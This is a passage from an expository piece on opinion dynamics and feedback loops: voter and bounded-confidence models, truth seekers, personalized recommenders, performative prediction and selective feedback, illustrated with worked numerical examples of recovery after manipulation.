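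Temporary pressure can also have permanent effects. Starnini and colleagues describe a version of the voter model by Mobilia (2023) with leftists, centrists and rightists, in which the outside influence again switches between two states. The population ends up either unanimous or frozen as a mixture of leftists and rightists, and the speed of switching affects which. The mixture freezes because leftists and rightists do not influence each other. Bounded-confidence models treat this kind of limit on influence more generally.

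### When people are also pulled toward their own past

In all of these models, people forget their old opinions as soon as they change them. Recommenders keep a record, and tend to show people more of what they chose before. De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2022), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, added such a record to the voter model. At each update, a participant copies somebody else with probability 1 − λ, and with probability λ adopts what their personal recommender suggests. The recommender suggests A with probability

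c^n / (1 + c^n),

where n is the number of past updates that left the participant with opinion A, minus the number that left them with opinion B. Everyone starts at n = 0. The constant c sets how quickly the recommender commits itself. At c = 1 it tosses a fair coin forever, which makes it an outside source with q = 50%. When c is large, it almost always suggests whichever opinion the person has had more often.

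Take the case of large c, and let m be A's lead, the share with opinion A minus the share with opinion B. For someone whose record favors B, n changes on average by

(1 − λ)m − λ

per round. The first term is the pull of other people and the second is the pull of the recommender. If the total is negative, the person's record becomes ever more firmly B. If it is positive, the record eventually flips to A. A split between two camps can therefore last only if the lead is smaller than λ/(1 − λ). Beyond that, the smaller camp dissolves and everyone agrees.

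Whether a population that starts evenly divided gets past this limit depends on its size. In the first rounds everyone's record is close to zero and wanders by chance, and it takes about 1/λ² rounds for two distinct camps to form. By then one opinion has, also by chance, built up a lead of roughly 1/(λ²√N), which is smaller in larger populations. Setting this equal to λ/(1 − λ) gives the critical size:

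N_c = (1 − λ)²/λ⁶ for λ below 1/2.

When λ is 1/2 or more, no lead is large enough to dissolve an established camp, so people can reach consensus only if they agree before camps form. The critical population size, N_c, is then 1/λ⁴. Populations usually reach consensus below this size and stay divided above it.

| Strength of personalization, λ | Critical population size | Shares of A at which a split can last |
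|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 810,000 | 44% to 56% |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 0.3 | about 670 | 29% to 71% |
| 0.4 | about 90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.5 | 16 | any |

Simulations by De Marzo and colleagues agreed well with these sizes, although the change from consensus to division is gradual. Larger populations can reach consensus when the recommender commits more slowly. With c = 1.01 and λ = 0.2, their formulas guarantee consensus up to a population of at least about 330,000, compared with 10,000 when c is large. Weak personalization made consensus arrive sooner than in the plain voter model.

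#### What a campaign does to the record

De Marzo and colleagues did not simulate a campaign, but the effect of one follows from their equations. When c is large, the expected share changes as

dx/dt = λ(p − x),

where p is the share of people whose record favors A. This is the equation for an outside source again, except that the source is now people's own past.

Memory therefore helps undo the effect of a short campaign. Suppose people have long records, split evenly between A and B, and manipulators briefly push A's share to 70%. The records have barely changed, so p is still about 50% and the share falls back toward it. At λ = 0.3, the gap halves about every 2.3 rounds.

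A long campaign changes the opinion histories that the recommenders rely on. If someone has held opinion B 50 more times than opinion A, their recommender starts favoring A after just over 50 updates at A. Once these histories have changed and p has reached 70%, the recommenders' influence, which used to restore the honest state, holds the corrupted one in place. A then leads by 40 percentage points. At λ = 0.3, a split can survive a lead of up to 43 points, so the population stays at about 70% indefinitely. At λ = 0.2, the limit is 25 points, so the remaining supporters of B also switch and A becomes unanimous. Stronger personalization can therefore stop the manipulation from spreading further, but it doesn't reverse it.

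This is hysteresis, and it comes from the record of past choices. In the plain voter model, a converted person is as easy to convert back as anyone else. Here, each extra round with the new opinion adds to the record in its favor, so the longer the campaign lasted, the longer it takes to convert people back. The model probably exaggerates this effect, since old choices never lose weight in it.

#### More than two opinions

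Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano (2022), in *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, extended the model to M opinions. Each recommender suggests the opinion its user has had most often, and the result is again consensus below some strength of personalization, λ_c, and lasting division above it. When there are few opinions compared with the number of people (M much smaller than the cube root of N), the threshold is about

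λ_c ≈ 2(M⁵N)^(−1/8).

With more opinions than that, but still far fewer than people, the threshold is about 1.3(NM²)^(−1/5). Simulations supported both formulas reasonably well. When everyone began with a different opinion, the theory failed to predict how the threshold changes with population size. In such simulations with 10,000 people, the population reached consensus at λ = 0.04, sometimes got stuck at 0.05, and never reached consensus at 0.08.

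In every case the threshold falls to zero as the population grows. Iannelli and colleagues conclude that even very weak personalization prevents consensus if there are enough people. But the number needed can be very large, since halving the threshold under the first formula takes 256 times as many people. With two opinions, De Marzo and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 10% for a million people and still about 3% for a billion. When λ is above 1/2, an opinion can survive with a single supporter, so manipulators who convert even a few people for long enough may leave a permanent remnant.

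### How far to trust these models

Voter models lack a restoring force only if people copy opinions in exact proportion to what they see. The result changes if the chance of switching is the share of people who disagree with you, raised to some power other than 1. If the power is 2, as when two randomly chosen people must both disagree with you, a 70% share grows to 100%. If it is 1/2, the share falls to 50%. Starnini and colleagues note that Latané (1981) found evidence for powers below 1 in several situations, and that zealots on one side then cannot force a consensus, however many there are. This would limit a lone manipulator, but the pull is toward an even split, which counts as recovery only if honest input would have produced one.

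These models leave out much else. Their agents don't weigh arguments, so only the zealots or the outside source can bring in information about what is true. In most of the models, any agent can copy any other. The personalized recommenders use only their own user's history, but Iannelli and colleagues point out that many real ones also use the histories of similar users.

Even so, some versions fit data well. Vendeville (2025), in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, tested a version with zealots and several opinions on Twitter data from the 2017 French presidential election. Its equilibrium closely matched individual users' political leanings, and it also identified pairs of like-minded users. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues (2014), cited by Starnini and colleagues, used a version with noise and travel between counties to reproduce the spread of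 county vote shares in US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. Mobilia and colleagues made a looser comparison with presidential elections, showing only that a population with zealots can fluctuate roughly as the national results do.

These are all fits to ordinary conditions, so we can learn little from them about recovery. Starnini and colleagues also describe European surveys in which individuals often change their minds but the overall distribution of opinions barely changes from year to year. Zealots or an outside source would produce that pattern, but so would a large population with no restoring force, because the share of people holding each opinion would drift only by chance and very slowly. We could distinguish the two cases only after something had pushed opinion away from its usual level.

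## In bounded-confidence models, can correction reach those who have drifted?

In most of the voter models, any participant could copy any other, however much they disagreed. Real people often ignore views that are too far from their own. Bounded-confidence models add this limit, so drift can also last because people have moved too far for the rest of the population to influence them.

### Two rules for listening

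An opinion is now a number between 0 and 1, such as how risky someone thinks a food additive is. The *confidence bound*, ε, is the largest difference of opinion across which one participant still influences another. The philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause set out the best-known version in 2002. In the model of Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, everyone updates at once, and each participant adopts the average of all opinions within ε of their own, counting their own:

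x_i(t + 1) = average of all x_j(t) for which |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε.

The Deffuant-Weisbuch model, which Deffuant, Neau and colleagues introduced in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, works through random meetings of two people. If their opinions x and x′ differ by less than the bound, each moves toward the other:

x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′).

The constant μ is at most 0.5, and at 0.5 both opinions move to their midpoint. If the opinions are further apart than the bound, neither changes.

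In both models, wide bounds tend to produce agreement and narrow ones leave several clusters. Hegselmann and Krause ran a simulation of 625 participants under three bounds, starting each run from the same set of random opinions. With a bound of 0.01, 38 opinions remained. With 0.15 there were two camps, and with 0.25 everyone agreed. Each run settled in fewer than 15 rounds.

Hegselmann and Krause also list a property that matters for recovery. Once a gap wider than ε opens between two neighboring opinions, it never closes. Everyone below the gap averages only with others below it, so nobody there can rise above the highest opinion among them. The same holds in reverse above the gap.

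Suppose 1,000 people all hold opinion 0.5 and the bound is 0.2. Manipulators contact 100 of them privately, move them to 0.65 and leave. In the next round everyone averages with everyone else, and the whole population settles at 0.515. If the manipulators had moved the 100 people to 0.75 instead, the gap of 0.25 would have exceeded the bound, and those people would have stayed at 0.75 forever. The bound therefore acts as a threshold below which most of the shift disappears.

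The 100 people stay at 0.75 only because nobody outside the group is close enough to influence them. If something moved them to 0.74, they would stay there too.

### Correcting in steps

Suppose one of these people is at 0.75 and gives any message within the bound the same weight as their own view. They ignore a correction at 0.5 because it is 0.25 away, which is outside the bound. A message at 0.6 is only 0.15 away, so it moves them to (0.75 + 0.6)/2 = 0.675. The correction is now 0.175 away, which is within the bound, so if they hear it again, they move to 0.5875.

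A correction that has no effect at first can work when it is repeated after intermediate messages have moved the person closer to it. Someone further away needs more of these messages. If a message influences only readers within 0.2 of it and moves them half the distance, a person at 0.95 needs at least three intermediate messages before a correction at 0.5 has any effect.

Whole groups can move in this way too. Pourgholi, Montazeri and Sabattini (2019) show that a stubborn minority can fully control the opinions in a Hegselmann-Krause population by changing its own position slowly, and they derive a maximum speed. The reason for a maximum is easy to see in a simple case. If n people share an opinion and m messengers stand ε away from them, averaging moves the n people by

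mε / (n + m)

per round. Messengers who keep moving faster than this lose contact. With 5 messengers, 100 drifted people and a bound of 0.2, the limit is about 0.0095 per round, so it takes six rounds to bring the group from 0.75 to below 0.70, where the other 900 people can influence it directly.

Gradual correction has two drawbacks. Manipulators can use the same method to lead a population step by step to a position it would have ignored at the start. The intermediate messages are also less accurate than the final one. If 0.5 is the honest opinion, a message at 0.6 helps someone at 0.75 but moves a person still at 0.5 to 0.55, so the messages have to go only to people who need them.

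Reconnecting the groups doesn't fully restore the honest state either. When 100 people at about 0.69 come within reach of 900 at 0.5, everyone ends up at about 0.52. The drifted group recovers most of the way, and the others move slightly toward it.

### Why a stronger signal can win fewer followers

In *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, Hegselmann (2014) modeled manipulators who stay, unlike those discussed so far. His "radicals" are zealots who all hold the same opinion and never change it. They can influence only people whose opinions are within the confidence bound of their own. A group of m radicals has the same effect as one charismatic leader whose opinion counts m times. He and Krause extended this in 2015 to constant signals in general.

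Hegselmann simulated 50 ordinary participants with evenly spaced opinions and between 1 and 50 radicals whose opinion was 0.9. For some confidence bounds, adding radicals slightly reduced the number of followers. For others, a few radicals won over no participants, a larger group won over all of them, and a still larger group won over fewer.

For example, suppose the bound is 0.2, the radicals are at 0.9, and two ordinary participants, A and B, are at 0.75 and 0.56. The radicals can influence A but not B, and A can influence B.

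With one radical, A moves to 0.737, the average of A's own opinion (0.75), B's (0.56) and the radical's (0.9), while B moves to 0.655. A and B stay in contact, and A keeps drawing B upward. After three rounds B is at 0.73, close enough for the radical to influence B directly, and both people end up at 0.9. With ten radicals, A jumps to 0.859 in the first round, while B again moves to 0.655. They are now 0.204 apart, too far to influence each other, so B stays at 0.655. In this example, up to eight radicals win over both people, and nine or more win over only A.

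The same mechanism applies to an honest campaign. A forceful correction may quickly win over the people who have drifted a little, leaving no one close enough in opinion to draw back those who have drifted further.

Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, studied populations with rival stubborn groups. In many cases, the most successful group was intermediate in size and held an opinion between the center and the extremes. Small changes in the model's settings could also determine which group attracted all the ordinary participants, so it would be hard to predict whether a particular correction would overcome a manipulator's influence.

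Hegselmann called his results preliminary. He ran each combination of settings once, always starting from the same evenly spaced opinions. But *Macroscopic Noisy Bounded Confidence Models with Distributed Radical Opinions* (Kolarijani, Proskurnikov and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) cites other numerical work that also found cases where a larger number of radicals attracted fewer followers.

#### When radicals also close minds

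In a second version of Hegselmann's model, people average their confidence bounds as well as their opinions. Radicals have a bound of zero, so contact with them makes others less open-minded. This generally reduced the number of converts, because less open-minded people are also harder for radicals to reach.

Contact with radicals probably makes converts much harder to win back by shrinking their confidence bounds, although Hegselmann did not simulate what happens after the radicals leave. If someone starts with a bound of 0.2 and is in contact with a single radical, the bound halves every round and is about 0.0002 after ten rounds. Gradual correction would then need thousands of tiny steps, unless contact with more open-minded people widened the bound again, and those people could have an influence only if their opinions were within 0.0002 of the convert's.

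### People who check for themselves

Nobody in these models has any access to the truth except through other people. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added *truth seekers*, who are also drawn toward the true value h:

x_i(t + 1) = α_i h + (1 − α_i) × (average of all opinions within ε of x_i).

The number α_i is the weight that person i gives to the truth. If everyone gives the truth some weight, however small, then under fairly weak conditions everyone reaches it.

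With α = 0, the 100 people at 0.75 would stay there, but even a small weight makes a large difference. If the truth is 0.5 and they each set α to 0.01, every round removes 1% of their error, and after 23 rounds they are within 0.2 of everyone else. After that, most of the correction comes from ordinary averaging.

Hegselmann and Krause conjectured from simulations that even if only some people seek the truth, all of those who do will reach it. Kurz and Rambau (2011) proved this in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*. People who give the truth no weight (α = 0) can distract truth seekers for a long time but not forever. The proof assumes that the weights truth seekers give to the truth, and the weights people give to one another, never fall below fixed positive minimums.

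People with α = 0 have no such guarantee. They reach the truth only if truth seekers influence them, directly or through a chain of people each within ε of the next. Kurz and Rambau call a person with no such chain "lost". In the example, truth seekers who gather at 0.5 never influence a group at 0.75 with α = 0. Hegselmann and Krause proved that a single truth seeker can lead everyone to the truth under certain conditions, which must keep the others within reach of the truth seeker's influence.

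A truth seeker who influences many people may move them slowly. If all n people hold opinions close enough to influence one another, and m of them are truth seekers who give the truth weight α, the average error shrinks by a fraction mα/n each round. With 10 truth seekers among 100 people and α = 0.1, the error halves about every 69 rounds. With only one truth seeker, halving it takes about 690 rounds.

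#### A recovery that comes undone

Knowing the confidence bound, the weights and the number of people is not enough to put a general limit on the time to reach the truth. Kurz and Rambau show why with two participants. In a numerical version of their example, the confidence bound and the truth are both 0.2. A truth seeker with α = 0.1 starts at 0.4, and someone who never checks starts at 0.001.

At first the truth seeker and the other person are too far apart to influence each other. The truth seeker's error shrinks by 10% a round and is less than 0.001 after 51 rounds. But that small movement also brings the other person within reach. In the next round the truth seeker averages with them, and its opinion falls to about 0.11, losing almost half of the 0.2 that had looked like a completed recovery. The two then approach the truth together, and their error halves about every 14 rounds.

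If the second person starts at 0.0001 instead, the fall comes after 73 rounds, and it can come arbitrarily late. Finding a system back in its honest state therefore doesn't rule out a later relapse, even if the manipulators never return. Kurz and Rambau prove that the truth seekers as a group need to go through only one such interruption.

#### Campaigns against checking

In *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, Douven and Hegselmann (2021) distinguish campaigns that promote a falsehood from campaigns that create doubt about a truth. They add to the model people who lie about their opinions and people who don't bother to look for evidence.

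The truth-seeker rule suggests that the second kind of campaign can do damage that a survey of opinions alone would miss. If it persuades people to stop checking, their α falls to zero, although their opinions may not change at first. If someone later pushes them away from the truth, they have nothing of their own to pull them back.

### Random noise can reconnect people

Small random changes in opinion can close a gap that averaging alone never would. *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (Su and Yu, 2017) added a random number between −δ and δ to everyone's opinion each round, to represent news, broadcasts and even rumors, and kept opinions between 0 and 1.

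With at least one truth seeker and sufficiently weak noise, everyone provably gets close to the truth eventually and stays there, wherever they started. Noise makes each group's opinions wander until some members of the two groups are close enough to influence each other. After that, the truth seekers can influence both groups.

The cost is that opinions never settle. With n people, m of them truth seekers with weight α, the theorem guarantees only that everyone ends up within

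δ × (1 + n/(mα))

of the truth. Su and Yu simulated 20 people, half of them truth seekers, with α = 0.5 and a bound of 0.2. Without noise, some people never reached the truth. With δ = 0.02, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.1 in the long run. If only one of the 20 were a truth seeker, the theorem would allow noise of no more than about 0.003, and the guaranteed error would still be about 0.13.

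The theorem also gives no useful estimate of how long reconnection takes. For the simulated group, the proof guarantees only about a 1 in 10^1180 chance of reconnection in any 98 rounds. Reconnection should actually be much faster, but larger groups will generally take longer because their members' random changes largely cancel out, so the group's average hardly moves.

Noise helps manipulators as well as truth seekers, because the theorem doesn't require the value h to be true. A persistent manipulator who gives weight α to a false value would bring everyone close to that value instead. Without truth seekers or manipulators, noise can still bring the groups together, but nothing determines where they end up. If the noise is too strong, people stop agreeing at all.

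### A recommendation that overshoots

A recommender doesn't have to wait for noise, since it can choose what each person sees. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, study a recommender that tries to move everyone to a target. Opinions now run from −1 to 1, and the target is 1. They replace the sharp bound with a smooth curve, so a recommendation u has less and less influence as it gets further from a person's opinion x. At each step,

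x becomes a × (weighted average of contacts' opinions) + (1 − a) × u × exp(−s(u − x)²).

Here a is the weight of other people and s is the sensitivity. The higher s is, the closer a recommendation has to be for people to accept it.

If everyone gets the same recommendation and s is 4, the result changes sharply when u exceeds about 0.78. Below that value, u is the only opinion on which everyone can settle together. Above it, a second stable state appears, much further from the target. Solving their equation gives the following values.

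| Recommendation u | Stable shared opinions | Boundary between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | none |
| 0.80 | 0.14 and 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 and 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 0.02 and 1.00 | 0.70 |

Suppose everyone starts at 0.3. A recommendation of 0.75 eventually brings them to 0.75, but one of 0.9 moves them down to 0.05, further from the target than they were at the start.

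Targeted recommendations avoid this. Grünter and colleagues show that the quickest policy is to give each person

u = x/2 + √(x²/4 + 1/(2s)), or 1 if that is smaller.

With s = 4, a person at 0 gets a recommendation of 0.35 and a person at 0.5 gets 0.68. Once someone reaches 0.875, the recommendation is the target itself. The policy brings everyone to the target, wherever they start. It corrects gradually, as in the worked example, but adds a rule for choosing each step.

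The recommender needs to know each person's opinion and sensitivity. Grünter and colleagues prove that when the sensitivity is uncertain, the recommender can safely assume the highest plausible value, though progress is then slower because the steps are smaller. In a simulation of 20 people with a true sensitivity of 7, a recommender that assumed 3 took steps that were too large, and the group failed to reach the target.

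#### What happens to a rejected message?

The second stable state depends on the questionable assumption that a rejected message pulls people toward the middle of the scale. When a recommendation is very far from someone's opinion, the last term of the equation is almost zero, but its weight stays at 1 − a. The person therefore averages in a value near zero, which is the middle of the scale.

For example, let a be 0.5 and let everyone start at 0.3. A recommendation of 0.9 contributes only 0.21 after the discount for distance, so everyone moves away from the recommendation, to (0.3 + 0.21)/2, or about 0.26. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, people who reject a message keep their opinion. Keeping it also fits better with confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs, which Grünter and colleagues give as their motivation. A stream of irrelevant recommendations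 may make some people lose interest and become more neutral, but Grünter and colleagues assume this without evidence.

Changing the assumption removes the second state. Let w = exp(−s(u − x)²) be the degree to which a person accepts the message, and let the rest of the weight go to their existing opinion. The last term then becomes

(1 − a) × (w × u + (1 − w) × x).

Any accepted part of the message now moves people toward u, and nothing pulls them toward zero, so they can settle together only at u. A bold recommendation is never worse than none, although it can work extremely slowly. With s = 4, people at 0.05 who hear a recommendation of 0.9 move by about 0.024 in the first round. With s = 20, they would need tens of thousands of rounds to move by 0.01. In practice, movement that slow is hard to distinguish from the permanent gap in the Hegselmann-Krause model.

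The revised version still supports moderate steps. The message that moves people most is always 1/√(2s) away from their current opinion. For s = 4 this is 0.35, the same step as in the original policy for someone at 0. The claim that overshooting does active harm is much less certain.

### When the recommender prefers similar views

Many recommenders mostly show people what they already agree with, which is the opposite of gradual correction. Sîrbu and colleagues, and later Pansanella and colleagues, studied bounded-confidence models with this kind of selection. In these models, the algorithm affects whom a person meets, and the person listens only to those whose opinions are within the bound.

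To estimate how much an algorithm's preference for similar people could slow recovery, suppose a person at 0.68 has 100 contacts at a distance of 0.01, while 900 other people are at 0.5. With a bound of 0.2, the person would listen to any of them. Let the chance of meeting a given person be proportional to 1/distance^γ, where γ is the strength of the algorithm's preference.

| Preference for similarity, γ | Share of meetings with the 900 |
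|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 3% |

At γ = 2, the person meets the majority about one-thirtieth as often as under random selection, so recovery begins much more slowly even though they are open to correction. They might look closed-minded from the outside, but changing the algorithm would help them, though not someone at 0.75. The recommender's own drift is a separate matter, and in some audits corrective videos reversed it.

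### How reliable is the threshold?

In the basic bounded-confidence model, a population can reach consensus at one bound and fail to reach it at a larger one. Making everyone a little more open-minded could therefore split a group that would otherwise have agreed. In 2002, Hegselmann and Krause described a smooth progression from many opinions to two camps to consensus as the bound increases. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) says that they had completely overlooked how wild and chaotic the transitions are, which Lorenz had described in 2006.

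For any set of starting opinions, only a finite number of confidence bounds make a difference to what happens. *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (2025) calls these values ε-switches. Hegselmann's algorithm finds them all, but it needs exact fractions, because the slightest rounding error can change who listens to whom. For instance, ordinary computer arithmetic makes 0.8 − 0.6 slightly larger than 0.2. With a bound of 0.2, a program would wrongly treat people at 0.6 and 0.8 as out of reach of each other, and the gap might then never close. Hegselmann expects such errors to affect many applications of the model.

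Real people don't calculate to sixteen decimal places, and their willingness to listen varies from day to day. This would obscure the subtlest of these effects and make the gaps between groups less permanent, since even a rare exchange across the confidence bound can bring two groups closer.

#### Looking for bounds in real data

In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of confidence bounds on Reddit and Twitter. They estimated users' opinions from the sentiment of their posts or from fact-checks of the links they shared, then measured the range of opinions among the people each user replied to or followed.

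These ranges were narrower than in randomized networks where each user had the same number of contacts. The difference was moderate, around 0.6 standard deviations, in the two datasets based on replies, which covered US politics and COVID-19. Similar opinions were most concentrated in the data on whom people followed, which covered contentious subjects such as abortion and gun control.

This evidence shows who interacts with whom, but the models are about who changes whose mind. People can reply to a post to attack it, and a narrow range of interactions may reflect what the platform showed them. The link between distance and frequency of contact was also noisy and differed between datasets, so the results don't establish a sharp cutoff. Researchers could test the models directly by showing people messages at different distances from their own view, measuring how far each person moved, and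 then checking whether intermediate messages made a previously ineffective one work.

Luan and colleagues found that users' ranges were often lopsided, usually extending further toward the locally mainstream position than toward more radical ones. This is encouraging for correction because, if people are also more easily influenced in that direction, a drifted minority could listen to the majority while the majority ignored it. Hegselmann and Krause call this a one-sided split.

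In the example with 1,000 people, suppose everyone's bound is 0.3 for lower opinions and 0.2 for higher ones. The 100 people at 0.75 now listen to the 900 at 0.5, but the 900 don't listen to them. In the first round the 100 move to 0.525, and in the second everyone moves to 0.5025. With a bound of 0.2 in both directions, the same 100 people would have stayed at 0.75.

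## What happens when a system is retrained on data it has shaped?

A bank that expects someone to default charges them more interest, which makes a default more likely. If they do default, the default becomes part of the data used to train the bank's next model. A manipulated model could therefore keep producing data that seem to justify it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, found a condition under which retraining erases the error instead.

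### When retraining forgets

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once the bank deploys a model, people respond to it, and their responses determine the data the bank collects. Retraining then picks the parameters with the smallest average loss on those data, where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data change with the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance the points of one must move to turn it into the other. The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the loss can have. When the loss curves sharply, a small change in the data barely moves its minimum.

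Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

εβ/γ.

If this ratio is 0.5, each round of retraining without further corruption at least halves the gap between a corrupted system and an identical one that received only honest data. After ten such rounds, the gap is at most a thousandth of what it was. Both systems approach the same *performatively stable* model, which retraining on its own data would leave unchanged.

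Their example of a biased coin translates easily into lending. Suppose there are two groups of borrowers, and without any influence from the bank, 60% of the riskier group and 40% of the safer group would default. The model predicts 50% + θ for the riskier group and 50% − θ for the safer one. Because predictions affect interest rates, the riskier group's actual default rate is 60% + 0.3θ. Retraining sets the prediction to the rate the bank observed, so

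θ becomes 10% + 0.3θ.

With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal in this example, so the ratio is 0.3. The table shows how the prediction for the riskier group changes from two starting points. In one, manipulators have corrupted the model so badly that it predicts default with certainty.

| Retraining rounds | Corrupted start | Honest start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
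| 1 | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| 2 | 67.5% | 63.9% | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 65.3% | 64.2% | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 64.6% | 64.3% | 0.3 points |

In the error formula from the beginning, k is 1 because the bank discards the old model and its data each time, and g is 0.3.

The same loop amplifies ongoing corruption. If manipulators add 7 points to the riskier group's recorded default rate in every round, the prediction eventually rises by 7/(1 − 0.3), or 10 points. When data is limited, Perdomo and colleagues' proof requires a ratio below one half and guarantees only that the model ends up close to the stable one.

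### Accurate and still harmful

The bank in the example ends up predicting that 64.3% of the riskier group will default, and 64.3% do. Without the bank's influence, 60% would have defaulted. The model caused the other 4.3 points, but someone auditing its accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the *performatively optimal* one, which has the lowest loss after accounting for its own influence on outcomes. In the example, the optimal model predicts a 75% chance of default for the riskier group, and 67.5% default. Its predictions are further off on average than the stable model's, but its squared error is slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230) because it pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. The model that minimizes the bank's loss function is therefore worse for riskier borrowers than the stable one.

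They also prove that the two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If people respond only weakly to predictions, retraining comes close to the lowest possible loss. But neither model is a good guide to what would be best for the borrowers.

### When people also respond to earlier models

Loan applicants may still be adapting to last year's criteria. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. The condition for convergence tightens from εβ/γ < 1 to

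ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

An example shows that the stricter condition is necessary. In it, the new outcome is 1 + ε × (the last outcome) + ε × (the prediction). Retraining sets the prediction to the last outcome, so each round multiplies the error by 2ε. Without memory (the last-outcome term), each round would multiply it by ε. At ε = 0.4, the error falls to 1% of its original size in about 5 rounds without memory and about 21 with it. At ε = 0.6, the system still recovers without memory, but with memory the error grows by 20% a round.

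Memory has this effect here because it adds to the model's total influence. Brown and colleagues also describe a population that only responds slowly, with a fraction δ of the data adjusting to the current model in each round. In the bank example, each round then multiplies the error by 1 − δ(1 − 0.3). If δ is 20%, the error takes about 31 rounds to fall to 1% of its initial size, compared with 4 when everyone responds at once, but the bank still reaches the same stable model.

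A simulation of slow responses to a model used credit data on 18,357 people, copied into three groups. One group reacted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. The model's accuracy became high long before the model stopped changing, except when people responded most strongly to it. An operator who monitors only accuracy could therefore conclude too early that a system has recovered.

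### When the condition fails

We can plot the next model against the current one, as an influence curve plots the next person's choice against past choices. The ratio εβ/γ limits the slope of that curve. If the slope is always below 1, the curve crosses the diagonal only once. Otherwise, there may be several stable models, each with its own basin of attraction. Dong and Ratliff (2021), cited by Brown and colleagues, studied such basins.

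A cutoff is enough to produce lock-in. Suppose the bank charges the riskier group a punitive rate whenever the model predicts that at least 70% of its members will default, and that this rate raises the group's defaults from 60% to 80%. Without manipulation, the model predicts 60% and stays there. If manipulators push the prediction to 75% once, the bank imposes the punitive rate and 80% of the group defaults. Retraining on these genuine data then moves the prediction to 80%, which keeps the punitive rate in place and defaults at 80%.

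Cutoffs can also make a system oscillate. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, which often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. Students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. If the help works well enough, students with low predictions get help and graduate, so the retrained system gives the next students high predictions and they get no help. In Perdomo and colleagues' simplest version of this loop, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

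Farina and Perdomo show that a broad class of learning methods, called *no-regret* methods, still reaches a weaker form of stability. Their average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. An equally weighted mixture of the models they produce becomes stable, however people respond. Finding a single stable model, by contrast, can be computationally intractable when εβ/γ is above 1. In the alternating example, retraining on all past data makes the prediction hover around one half.

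This result rules out endless chasing, but a stable system can still be locked in. The bank that predicts 80% also has no regret, because no other prediction would fit the defaults it keeps causing.

Reusing old data can slow recovery from an attack. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) found in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge in more situations, and often faster, but those data may include the corrupted rounds. If the bank in the first example gave equal weight to every round since the attack, its error would shrink in proportion to the number of rounds to the power −0.7, much as in the urn models. Cutting the error to a tenth would take about 27 times as many rounds as had already passed, compared with two rounds if the bank used only the latest data.

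### The item nobody sees

A recommender gets feedback only on what it shows, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This *selective feedback* can preserve an error even if no one's tastes or behavior change.

Suppose 10% of viewers click on video A and 5% click on video B. B has a long record, and its recorded rate is also 5%. A has 10 clicks from 100 showings. Bots then view A's listing 150 times without clicking, so its recorded rate falls to 10 out of 250, or 4%. If the recommender always shows the video with the higher recorded rate, it shows B every time. A gets no new showings, so its recorded rate stays at 4% after the bots leave.

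If the bots had instead inflated B's rate to 12%, the recommender would have shown B to real viewers, who would have clicked less often and brought the rate back down. The recommender therefore corrects rates that are falsely high but not ones that are falsely low. The opposite happened in the comment-voting experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, where readers could still see comments with fake down-votes and corrected those votes, but did not correct fake up-votes.

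Random exploration fixes the buried video. If the recommender shows A in 1% of cases, A needs about 50 real showings to draw level with B, which takes about 5,000 recommendations. A more efficient method is to give little-tested items a bonus. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, use one such rule, called *upper confidence bound* or UCB, which ranks items by

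average click rate + √(2 ln f(t) / T), with f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)².

Here t is the number of steps so far and T is how often the recommender has shown the item. A has 250 recorded showings, so at t = 10,000 its bonus is 33 percentage points. If B has had about 10,000 showings, its bonus is 5 points, so the recommender tries A again immediately. The bots' fake views reduced A's bonus by making its record look more reliable, but not by enough to prevent this.

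### When exposure changes the user

Jiang and colleagues were mainly interested in drift in the user. In their model, a person's interest in an item is a number μ, and the probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), or 50% when μ is zero. Each time the recommender shows the item, μ rises by δ if the person clicks and falls by δ if they don't. The average change per showing is therefore

δ × (2 × probability of a click − 1).

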